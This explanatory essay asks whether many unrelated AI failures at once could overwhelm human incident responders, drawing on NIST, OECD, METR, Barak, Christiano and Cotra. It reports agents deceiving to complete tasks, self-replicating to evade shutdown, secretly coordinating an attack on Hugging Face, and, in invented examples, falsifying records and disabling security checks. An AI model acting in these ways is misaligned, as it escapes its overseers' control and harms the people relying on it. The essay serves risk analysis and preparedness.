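# Could many unrelated AI failures at once exhaust the human capacity to respond?

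## What responding to an AI incident takes, and what saturation means

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system does something its operator did not allow and someone has to respond. For example, a company's purchasing agent places orders that nobody approved, or a coding agent under test finds a way onto the open internet. A competent team can usually handle one such incident. But if forty happen in one week, at forty organisations, in systems that were built by different developers and have no contact with one another, there may not be enough competent teams, with enough tools and authority, to handle them all before the delay itself causes damage.

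Response capacity is the number of incidents per day that the available people, tools and authority can handle to an adequate standard. If forty incidents arrive in a week and capacity is four a day, twelve cases are still open at the end of the week, and those that nobody has started on form the backlog. A backlog can be harmless, but saturation means that incidents arrive faster than responders can handle them for long enough that late or absent responses add to the harm. For example, an AI purchasing agent might keep placing orders all weekend because the only engineers who can withdraw its payment credentials are still busy with a case from Thursday.

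Failures are independent when the systems neither communicate nor share a cause, so that one failure makes another no more likely. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent might double-book an operating theatre while a freight company's agent, running on a different model, reroutes a lorry without permission. A common cause is one fault or condition that makes many systems fail in the same period. An example from ordinary software is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response* recounts how one faulty update to a security product for Windows disrupted airlines, banks and retailers around the world. A common cause can do more damage at once, but a single diagnosis then serves every victim. Forty independent failures need forty diagnoses, and the same people may have to make them, since unrelated faults may still reach one forensic firm, one cloud provider or one regulator.

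### The stages of a response and who carries them out

The United States has had an official outline of AI incident response since October 2026. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the national standards institute, NIST, and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, group ten voluntary practices under five headings: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.) Dividing the work more finely, into seven stages that overlap in practice, makes it easier to see who is busy and when.

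The developer, who built the model, or the deployer, who runs it in a business or public service, is first responsible for detecting an incident. Either may miss it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security vendor cites Anthropic's admission that a false tip from one of its models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Responders start work only when a failure is discovered, so failures that happened months apart can need a response in the same week if somebody finds them together.

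Triage means sorting cases by how urgent they are and how much a response would help. The deployer's own staff are usually best placed to do it, because severity depends on where the system is used. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* gives the example of a model whose errors are more serious when the subject is medicine than when it is trivia.

Containment means stopping an incident from doing further harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Microsoft puts it ahead of investigation and wants at least one containment measure ready to run within 60 minutes of a team declaring an incident. A deployer can normally switch off its own agent, but withdrawing a faulty model version from all users is the developer's job. According to a lawyer's summary in The National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the American agencies also want developers to pause similar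 agents, revoke any credentials the agent obtained and rebuild the compromised environments.

Investigation takes longer and needs people who are harder to find. The same summary lists what the developer should keep: model weights, intermediate checkpoints, network logs, reasoning traces, and even the tool calls that the controls rejected. Humans then verify the key facts, and models from a different family cross-check them. Outside investigators sometimes join. Globaia's *Already Happening* reports that three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises after the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

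The developer and deployer share responsibility for repair, which can take days or weeks. One recommended check is to replay the incident against the strengthened controls to see whether they would have caught it. Microsoft adds a watch period after each fix because a system whose outputs vary may pass a test once and fail it the next time.

During this work, the developer or deployer should also notify the people whose systems the agent touched, and a regulator or other public body where the law requires it. Each of those parties may then have to open its own response. The TechRadar author estimates that about half of the roughly thirty cases that four frontier laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026 reached somebody outside the laboratories, so a count of incidents at the laboratories understates the number of teams responding.

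The last step is the policy decision on whether the system may run again, whether others like it must stop, and whether the rules need to change. Inside a company, the leadership decides, and the agencies want it to record the risk it is accepting. A regulator or minister makes the decisions that reach beyond the company. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for comprehensive emergency protocols for the extreme case, in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI.

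### Three capacities that can run out at different times

Treating response capacity as one number is misleading because the stages draw on different people. Three kinds of capacity matter for the forty-incident week, though this division is inferred from the stages and is not an official scheme. Investigative capacity is the ability to find out what happened, and it depends largely on people who can interpret agent transcripts, logs and model behaviour. Technical capacity is the ability to stop and fix failures, which takes engineers with the right access and a working way to push out a fix. Political capacity is the attention and authority of the people who can make the decisions, from a chief executive accepting a risk to a minister ordering a suspension.

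In the imagined week, most deployers might switch off their own agents within hours, and technical capacity is sufficient. By Wednesday, the few outside specialists who can reconstruct an agent's actions are fully booked. The minister's office has no decisions to make until Friday, when three of the forty cases turn out to involve hospitals and three requests for a decision arrive in one afternoon.

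A shortage of one kind also affects the others. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that responders who don't understand the scope of an AI incident may suspend far more of a system than they need to. This is a small version of a general shutdown, which stops every system of a kind in one action instead of handling cases one by one. Officials might choose a general shutdown deliberately, or end up with one because nobody had time to find out which systems were safe.

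It is hard to establish how much of each capacity exists, but the available evidence is not encouraging. A March 2026 NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment found a shortage of qualified AI specialists, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, said in its report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable that response capacity "exists on paper only". Staff numbers also overstate how many people are available to respond. Microsoft recommends rotation and regular breaks for people who handle harmful material, and acknowledges that both reduce the number of responders at work.

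### Why AI incidents are harder than ordinary IT incidents

To fix a conventional software fault, an engineer reproduces the failure with the same input, traces it to a line of code, patches it and reruns the test. Much of that routine doesn't work with AI. NIST held a workshop on the problem on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice dated 2 November, announced the resulting report, Internal Report 8621.

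The first difficulty is that investigators often cannot reproduce the behaviour. An AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov notes in its account of the report, so running the agent again may not show what it did the first time. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues in his workshop abstract, published in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), that the forensic work fails unless the organisation recorded the conditions needed for a rerun before anything went wrong.

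One agent may also hold permissions for email, a code repository, a payments system and a cloud account, so cutting a single machine off the network leaves the other services within its reach. Participants therefore wanted containment to be based on the agent's permissions, though responders can still face hard choices. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident team at Amazon Web Services, described responders having to choose between stopping an agent halfway through a task, rolling back the model, and isolating a document store that other systems depend on.

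Missing logs also limit the response. James Perry, head of incident response at CrowdStrike, called AI infrastructure "ephemeral, often unlogged, and architecturally complex". Where records exist, a model provider, reseller or cloud company may hold them, and the deployer may have no contractual right to see them quickly. Extra staff would not fix this shortage, unlike the others.

All this is expert testimony, some of it from people whose employers sell incident response, and it does not establish how much longer an AI incident takes than a comparable IT one. The speakers also disagreed less with traditional practice than the list of difficulties suggests. Saul said that AI incidents do not call for a new discipline, and Lambros said that the classical life cycle still applies, with one specific weakness in each phase. The NIST report, as MeriTalk quotes it, concludes only that existing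 life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete". Even if existing practice mostly applies, longer cases would make saturation more likely. If cases take twice as long, the same teams can handle only half as many in a given time, and waiting times can much more than double once the teams are nearly always busy.

### Incident command, and what happens when incidents collide

Fire services and software companies have a well-tried way of organising the response to a single incident. Great Circle's *Area Command*, by a consultant who used to lead incident management at the messaging company Slack, describes the software version. An incident commander coordinates the whole response and deals with everyone outside it. In a complex case, a tech lead takes over the technical work and pieces together what failed from specialists who each know one part. Together, the two can direct perhaps eight to ten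 active responders. Beyond that, the response splits into workstreams, each with its own lead, so a large incident occupies experienced coordinators as well as engineers.

Simultaneous incidents become a problem when they need the same resource. Slack, with a few thousand engineers, often had half a dozen incidents open on a normal weekday, each with its own commander, and they seldom got in one another's way. Great Circle gives an example of three incidents that do conflict, because their fixes are all ready but there is only one pipeline for releasing them. In the first, customers are getting errors, and in the second, a partner's connection is down. The third looks minor, but within hours its queue of unprocessed data will cause worse failures than either of the others. Each commander argues for their own incident, and none has enough information to rank all three.

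Responders then have three options. They can leave the incidents separate, if one can wait an hour without much loss. They can combine them, if they turn out to be symptoms of a single fault. Or they can keep them separate and put one coordinator above them to decide who gets the scarce resource. The Incident Command System, which fire departments use, calls the last arrangement Area Command. For example, after several tornadoes, people may be trapped in a school gym and in a flattened neighbourhood while a gas fire threatens an apartment block. An area commander decides where the heavy-rescue teams go first and leaves each scene to its own commander. Slack did something similar about twice a year, typically for about an hour.

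This is one practitioner's experience with ordinary software, and parts of it may not carry over to the forty-incident week. Great Circle advises against merging incidents hastily, because concurrent incidents are common, related ones are much rarer, and a mistaken merger is messy to undo. With AI incidents, though, it may take a lot of work to tell whether failures are related. On the Tuesday, nobody knows whether the forty failures are independent or the early signs of one fault in a widely used model, and finding out takes time from investigators who already have too little.

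The other feature is authority. Slack's area commander could turn to executives, and a city's area commander can turn to elected officials. Forty companies in a dozen countries have no common superior, and the American practices are voluntary and addressed to each organisation separately. Unless a government steps in, the incidents are handled separately, and the scarce specialists go to whoever calls first or pays most.

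### The OECD's definition of an AI disaster

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, includes limited capacity to cope in its draft definition of an AI disaster. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) ranks incidents by severity. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm. A serious incident involves graver harm, such as death or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources", in the wording reproduced by the trade association techUK.

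The OECD defines an incident by harm. The American agencies define an "SI control incident" as a significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits, and they exclude cases in which an attacker planted the instruction. Both definitions are somewhat narrow for assessing workload. An agent that escapes its test environment and hurts nobody still occupies a team for days, and the team may not know at first whether an attacker was involved.

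The OECD's top category, "AI disaster", is still the official concept closest to saturation, because it measures an event against the resources of the people facing it. The same failure could be a disaster for a small town but not for a capital city. By the same reasoning, it could be a disaster when responders are busy elsewhere but not in a quiet week. It is less clear whether forty moderate incidents could together count as an AI disaster. The definition requires a serious incident, and none of the forty has to be serious on its own. The phrase "series of events" might cover them jointly, but it fits poorly when the events have nothing in common except the people who must deal with them.

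## The case that unconnected AI failures could overwhelm responders

No single author seems to have made the whole argument that unrelated AI failures could exhaust the people who respond to them. Security analysts, infrastructure researchers and writers on loss of control each hold parts of it. Joined together and put as strongly as possible, it runs as follows:

1. Organisations are putting AI systems to work faster than they are adding people who can respond when one fails.
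2. Each system has some chance, in any given week, of a failure that people have to deal with.
3. Dealing with such a failure is slow and takes skills that few people have.
4. When failures arrive faster than responders can handle them, some have to wait, and some of those get worse.
5. Humans could therefore lose control of many AI systems in the same period, even though the systems have no plan, no alliance and no contact with one another.

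"Lose control" has a fairly modest meaning here. Harmful systems keep running, or their effects keep spreading, because nobody gets to them in time.

Responders' workload depends on the number of AI systems multiplied by the chance that each one fails. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 systems each have a one in 10,000 chance per week of a failure that needs specialist investigators. Ten such failures then occur in an average week, and if each takes a team two weeks to investigate, twenty teams are just enough. If the number of systems grows tenfold while engineers halve the failure rate, the average rises to fifty failures a week, and responders need a hundred teams, five times as many as before, even though each system is safer.

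### More systems, and failures without an attacker

Gartner (2026), a business research firm, predicts that the average company in the global Fortune 500 will use more than 150,000 AI agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for AI agents. Meanwhile, the cybersecurity workforce grew by 0.1% in 2024, to 5.5 million people, according to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets*.

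This comparison is rough because many of those agents will be small assistants that can do little damage, and cybersecurity staff are not the only responders. Gartner also sells advice on managing AI, so it may benefit from a high forecast. But even if the forecast were a hundred times too high, the number of agents per company would still grow a hundredfold in three years.

The chance of failure may be rising too. In a separate forecast, Gartner (2026) predicts that 15% of companies' generative AI applications will suffer at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. A company with 200 typical applications would go from at least six major incidents a year to at least thirty, or one every twelve days. However, security incidents include attacks. Gartner also links the rising risk to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and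 data. Failures caused by weaknesses in one shared standard are not independent, so part of this forecast supports the rival worry about common causes.

Failures without an attacker fit this argument better. At a June 2026 conference, Gartner analyst Craig Porter said he expects at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions to come from breaches of a company's own policies, including misguided AI behaviour, rather than from malicious attacks, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*.

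METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to do so. It drew on public reports, incidents that companies disclosed privately, and its own tests. Agents can cheat in this way to finish their own tasks without encouragement from other agents.

### Slow work and scarce skills

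Porter also told the conference that traditional incident response "no longer scales". By the time a team investigates an AI system, he said, the system may already have made thousands of decisions, and the team has to examine its behaviour and design even though there may be no intruder to find. This supports the premise that the work is slow, but not the conclusion that many failures at once could overwhelm responders, because he was describing how large a single case can become.

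His colleague Christopher Mixter said in March that most security teams lack clear processes for AI incidents, which can therefore take longer to resolve and require far more effort. Gartner (2026) predicts that incidents involving custom-built AI applications will take up half of companies' cybersecurity response work by 2028.

Hiring more people would help only if they had the right skills. In a survey by ISC2 (2025), an association of cybersecurity professionals, 95% of respondents reported at least one skill need, and 59% described critical or significant needs. The previous year's survey found that the biggest gap was in AI skills. Some of the same people are also needed to deal with the large number of software flaws discovered in 2026.

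The most developed account of response capacity as a source of risk is in *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The paper covers frontier AI in critical infrastructure such as power, water and healthcare, and treats response capacity as one of five dimensions of security risk. The other four are new capabilities for attack and defence, routes by which attackers get in, the spread of failures between systems, and who really controls the outcome.

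Thapa and colleagues identify four limits on capacity. Security teams lack AI expertise, and their tools and response plans for AI are immature. Regulation and governance lag behind adoption. Defenders also have to wait for procurement and approval, while attackers can adopt new AI tools immediately. They conclude that these limits amplify the other four dimensions of risk by delaying detection and constraining the response.

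One proposal is to judge defences by the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to effective containment. That includes the time needed to check the alert, interpret it, escalate it, get a decision approved, and confirm that the danger has stopped. This measure is useful for the overload argument because a case can get stuck at any step that needs a person. Even if a detector raises the alarm within a second, containment may be delayed if the manager who must approve a shutdown is dealing with another emergency.

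The review is mostly about attacks, and it looks at how ready organisations are, not how many cases they could handle at once. It therefore does not show that unrelated failures would exhaust capacity. Its authors linked only 35 of the 226 sources they retained to response capacity, compared with 157 to new capabilities.

### How a neglected incident can grow

The argument requires that some incidents get harder to contain over time, rather than ending when someone switches the system off. The most extreme example is rogue replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new computers, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites METR's 2024 analysis of this threat in describing future systems that might adapt to attempts to shut them down.

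The difficulty comes partly from how little hardware a copy needs. Barnett explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but only a few are needed to run it. An agent that starts on one company's server could therefore end up on machines in many places. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that no party would have the authority to enforce a shutdown across all of them.

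Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous system could be extraordinarily difficult to stop. He cites a RAND study of measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet and warns that even these might not be enough. He also accepts that some self-replicating systems might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has since examined how close real agents are to this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or made one that would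 survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

This is reassuring for a single incident, but it assumes an active investigation and a high-priority effort, and a company cannot give everything high priority. If its investigators are busy with three other cases, a rogue deployment they would normally find in a day might run for two weeks. METR does not make this argument, but it is the most direct connection between METR's findings and saturation.

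Rogue replication is an imperfect example of unconnected failure, because a thousand copies of one system share an origin. But it shows how one neglected incident can leave responders with a thousand places to search. Most incidents would grow in more ordinary ways, if at all. For example, other programmers might copy faulty code.

### Neither an alliance nor slow erosion

A more familiar fear is that AI systems will band together. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might respond to something similar. Participants played senior US national security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many said that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so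 widely. RAND's preparedness report by Somani and colleagues also covers planning for such emergencies.

Defenders facing an alliance of AI systems can try to intercept the systems' messages or work out their plan, which isn't possible when failures are unconnected. The overload argument also assumes much less about the AI. METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, and the argument would hold even if none ever did. However, an alliance could wait until responders were busy, or attack the responders themselves. Unconnected systems would do either only by chance, so an alliance of the same size should be more dangerous.

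The overload argument also differs from the worry about slow erosion, in which many AI systems each cut small corners, perhaps by skipping a test or leaving an awkward result out of a summary. No single case would justify an investigation, but together, over several years, they might reduce human oversight to a formality. The overload argument is about failures that are each serious enough to need an urgent response, and the number arriving in the same week matters most.

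### Four failures in one fortnight

In this invented example, four organisations use AI systems from different developers. On Monday, a bank discovers that its refund agent has been paying disputed claims it should have passed to staff. On Wednesday, a hospital group finds that its scheduling agent has been marking follow-up scans as complete when they never took place.

On Thursday, the operators of a code repository learn that a maintenance agent has switched off a security check in a popular software library. The following Monday, a laboratory discovers that an agent running its experiments has copied itself to a rented server to get round a time limit, and nobody knows whether the copy is still running.

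Each organisation's engineers switch off the original agent within hours, and no minister has to decide anything yet. But all four organisations need to know exactly what their agent did, and they all call the same forensic firm. The firm has two teams that can do this work, and each case takes one team six working days.

| Organisation | Working day of call | Team starts | Team finishes | Working days lost waiting |
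|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Hospital group | 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Code repository | 4 | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| Laboratory | 6 | 9 | 14 | 3 |

The two forensic teams are the first shared resource to run out, on the first Thursday, when only three cases are open. They could handle more than twenty such cases over three months, so the problem is that the cases overlap.

The delay does more harm in some cases than in others. The bank's losses stopped growing when it switched off the agent, but programmers keep downloading the faulty library over the weekend, and by Tuesday several hundred other projects may have to check their own software. The firm could have sent a team to the repository first, but then the hospital's patients would have waited longer for their missed scans. If the laboratory's copy is still running, it has three more working days to spread.

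By the second week, officials want to know whether one attacker is behind all four failures. The answer could matter a great deal, because participants in RAND's exercise favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. But the same two forensic teams have to investigate this too.

Small changes to the example would remove most of the trouble. With a third team, the repository would not have to wait and the laboratory would wait only one day. Even without a third team, the repository's operators might not need to wait for an investigator. They could undo every change the agent had made in the past month, which would lose some useful fixes but stop new downloads of the faulty version that afternoon.

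### What the argument still has to show

To overwhelm responders, serious failures would have to arrive fast enough to fill the available capacity. Whether they do depends on how many cases a week need the same few people, and how often those cases cluster by chance. It can't be judged from the number of agents alone, because the owner's staff may be able to handle most failures themselves.

The response would also have to get worse once those people were fully occupied. That could happen if cases grow while they wait, or if a hurried investigator closes the laboratory's case without finding the second server.

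The argument also holds only if organisations cannot easily switch off doubtful systems. If they can switch off every one for a week with little disruption, much of the backlog becomes a list of temporarily unavailable services. The argument is strongest where switching a system off would itself hurt people, as it might in a hospital, or where copies are running on machines that the owner cannot reach.

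## The case that responders would keep up, and the case that shared causes matter more

The overload argument has two main replies. One is that responders would keep up, because most failures would be minor and defences would improve as AI spread. The other is that failures that share a cause or set one another off are a greater danger than unconnected ones. Nobody seems to have answered the overload argument directly, so both replies take some inference from work that was mostly about misuse, misalignment or networks of AI agents.

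### Why responders might keep up

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to the view that responders would keep up. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology that will spread gradually and that institutions can adapt to. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says of readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

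They expect most failures to appear while the stakes are low, because an AI system has to prove reliable on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make consequential ones. They imagine someone telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down immediately and redesign it. If organisations are this careful, the owner's staff should be able to handle most incidents themselves or put them off for a few days.

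That caution may not last. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks when they wrote the essay, and they called the adoption rate a key metric to track. A system could also behave well in minor jobs and badly in important ones. They regard deliberate deception of this kind as an engineering problem and say AI can help detect it.

Another reason for optimism is that one repair can resolve many incidents. If a faulty model version is behind thirty incidents, its developer can address them all by withdrawing that version. That would not fix thirty unrelated faults, but a defence that works regardless of the cause might help with those too. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, where the best protections are email filters, browser safeguards and staff training, whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Similarly, a bank could cap the amount that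 any agent may pay out in a day, which would limit the loss from a misread policy, a bad update or a stolen password.

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) that repairs at scale need preparation. Finding a software flaw is little help without a system for sending out signed patches. Even then, a method known to be flawed can stay in use for decades. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method of checking that data is unaltered, had weaknesses. Practical attacks followed in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

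AI could also do some of the responders' work. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks, in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Fuzzers have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years, and attackers could download them freely. Defenders still gained more from them, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while teenagers could take down major websites. OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense* now calls for AI-powered defence that operators of critical infrastructure can deploy. However, if AI finds flaws faster, someone will also have more flaws to fix.

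Barak has a proposal that would make capacity grow automatically. He wants developers to spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power on safety research, monitoring and mitigation. The arithmetic is favourable if response capacity grows in proportion to the number of AI systems. Let N be the number of systems, p the chance that each fails in a week, h the weeks of work per failure, and k the number of response teams per system. Utilisation, the share of capacity in use, is then

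N × p × h ÷ (k × N) = p × h ÷ k

and the number of systems cancels out. In the earlier illustration, ten times as many systems with half the failure rate needed a hundred teams instead of twenty. If the number of teams had also grown tenfold, there would be two hundred, and on average half would be free.

This works only as far as computing power can replace people. Barak's strategy could increase the load on investigators, because he thinks detection matters more than prevention and wants monitors to raise the alarm at lower thresholds. He sees the downside as the resources needed to investigate the alarms, the same resources that would run short under the overload argument. In a comment on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he adds that some detection will always be necessary if even a small fraction of AI systems are misaligned.

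He is more reassuring about the damage a misaligned system could do, which he thinks depends on the system's power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's present arsenal might have let it rule much of the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. By the same reasoning, forty misbehaving agents among millions of working ones would face defenders with far greater resources, though those resources would help only if the defenders could use them in time.

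Responders might not need to handle each case if they can switch off every system of the relevant kind. Narayanan and Kapoor's robot is the simplest example, because its owner can do without it for a while. They do not claim that a hospital or a power company could temporarily do without everything it runs, which would be a much larger claim.

### Whether early incidents would bring investment

The keep-up view also depends on early incidents persuading people to prepare for later ones. *Resilience in the age of AI*, from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, compares AI with fire. Fires destroyed cities, and societies gradually developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. RAND suggests there is also a competitive motive, because firms and countries that manage damaging AI incidents well may gain an advantage over their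 rivals if such incidents become more common.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 prompted the company's chief executive to call for measures that included $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Barak thinks governments can move fast too, and cites how quickly they imposed harsh restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

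Barak's own example of aviation is less encouraging. Airlines had strong reasons to avoid crashes, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took fifty years to fall about a hundredfold. He expects AI to advance much faster than that and says safety will not take care of itself.

Kapoor and Narayanan want more resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This requires lawmakers to fund it, agencies to cooperate and someone to build early warning systems. They describe the policy record so far as "underwhelming". A guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, says institutions must react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee. Their optimism therefore depends on work that governments have mostly not done, and they don't predict that existing responders could cope with whatever happens.

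### Why failures that depend on one another could be worse

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail in a typical week, and more than twenty hardly ever do. If all 1,000 share one fault that has a 1% chance of appearing each week, none fail in most weeks, but all of them fail in a week when the fault appears. Both cases average ten failures a week, but a response team of ordinary size could handle only the first.

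A shared cause can also weaken the defences. Organisations often use several safeguards in the hope that one will work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that how well this works depends on how far the safeguards tend to fail under the same conditions. If three monitors all miss the same kind of misbehaviour, they offer little more protection than one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists a similar lesson from the July attack, that security controls must be independent of one another.

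*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why shared faults may become common. Few organisations can afford to build cutting-edge models, so a small number of similar models will probably power many of the world's agents. Those agents would share biases, security weaknesses and ways of failing. Separate models may also resemble one another because their training data overlap, or because developers train one model on text that another produced. The report notes an opposing trend, as newer developers such as DeepSeek have built strong models more cheaply.

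Failures can also spread when AI systems interact. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested how well it could answer factual questions from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That model is several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the mechanism is general. Each rewrite may introduce only a small error, and the next one builds on it.

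Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this view. They warn that when many applications rely on the same model, one weakness exposes them all, and compare this with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes how dependent failures could end in catastrophe. Christiano is an AI alignment researcher, and the second half of his essay concerns systems that seek influence. He thinks training could produce such systems by accident, because a system that wants influence has good reason to perform well while its developers are deciding whether to use it. The argument then runs in six steps:

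1. Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless, so people give them more responsibility.
2. Some fail badly from time to time. An automated company might run off with its investors' money, for example.
3. People broadly understand the problem, but they cannot measure the overall risk, and a solution may be expensive. They wait for a clear warning.
4. Society becomes so dependent on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour.
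5. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a local shock, and a few automated systems fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained for, and those systems fail too. Frightened people make mistakes of their own.
6. Recovery is impossible, because the systems that remain are too sophisticated for people to remove.

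The fifth step can happen without any influence-seeking. Imagine that a storm closes a large port. Freight agents that have only handled normal traffic send every lorry to the same two depots. Hospital purchasing agents respond to the missing deliveries by ordering three times what they need. A bank's fraud agent blocks the payments because it has never processed orders like these. The agents come from different developers, exchange no messages and share no goal, but each failure makes the next more likely. The emergency officials who might sort it out are busy with the storm.

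Christiano's argument supports the worry about overload. He expects the unrecoverable failure to come at a moment of weakness, when a given number of failures does more damage than usual. A backlog of unrelated AI incidents could create such a moment, though he does not mention one. In his third step, he also says that if responders become good at stopping small failures early, there may be no medium-sized ones to serve as a warning. This is a problem for the view that responders would keep up, because their success could delay the investment that view relies on.

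Christiano's essay describes a scenario and offers no data. He writes that any precise picture of catastrophe is highly unlikely to come true. In the comments on the essay, he said that in his median outcome, people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also called unity and stability a stopgap, because they would postpone this kind of failure without removing the systems that cause it.

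Another researcher, Carl Shulman, doubted in the same discussion that the world would stay in a middling state for long. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the earlier damage. If they had lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose almost all control over the future. If he is right, the overload argument's period of many moderate, repairable failures might be short.

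### Cotra's reading of the Hugging Face attack

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, published her account in August 2026. The investigators learned that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found ways to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Cotra had at first assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created the rest. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that, according to OpenAI executives, the agents had worked together for months before the attack.

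Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating involved a single agent that altered a test or opened an answer file. Cotra felt that the attack was more than halfway from such cases to a full AI takeover that would begin with control of an AI company. She expects that agents will be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment within about six months. She also fears that investigators may never get another warning this clear, because later agents could hide their tracks better.

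Cotra's account weakens an assumption of the overload argument, because it shows that agents run separately can still fail together. Responders who treated such an attack as hundreds of unrelated cases would miss the most important fact about it, which is that the agents were cooperating. But these agents belonged to one company, were taking the same kind of test and could all reach the same software repository. A hospital's scheduling agent and a freight company's routing agent would have much less reason to cooperate and fewer shared systems through which to do it. Cotra's estimate of how close the attack came to a takeover is her personal judgement.

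### When a shared cause has a shared cure

A surge of failures is most likely to exhaust responders when the failures share a cause, but one diagnosis can then serve every victim, as in the CrowdStrike outage. Suppose forty organisations each have a failure that takes a team six days to diagnose and one day to clean up. If the failures are unrelated, the work takes 280 team-days. If they share a cause, responders need one diagnosis and forty clean-ups, which take 46 team-days.

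The saving from a shared fault depends on how much of the work each organisation must do itself. If each clean-up takes ten days, because staff have to check thousands of patient records or payments, a shared fault reduces the total only from 640 team-days to 406. These totals leave out the work of discovering that the fault is shared. All forty organisations may also need help on the same morning.

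The different kinds of connection affect responders in different ways:

| Connection between failures | How they arrive | What could end them |
|---|---|---|
| None | A fairly steady flow, with some clusters by chance | A separate repair for each, or a general limit such as a payment cap |
| One faulty model or update | A sudden surge | One repair, followed by local clean-up |
| Each failure disturbs other systems | A surge that grows | Slowing or isolating systems until conditions return to normal |
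| Agents that cooperate | Whenever the agents choose | Cutting their communications and access, if responders can find them all |

This complicates one remedy suggested by Hammond and colleagues, which is to use a greater variety of models. Variety makes a mass failure less likely, but it also means each repair fixes fewer cases. With forty different models, there could be fewer disasters and more work for investigators. Their other suggestions, to release updates gradually and monitor agents for correlated behaviour, avoid this trade-off. A developer that sends an update to 1% of customers first may find a fault while there are only a few cases.

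### Six questions on which the views part

These views disagree about matters that evidence can at least partly settle:

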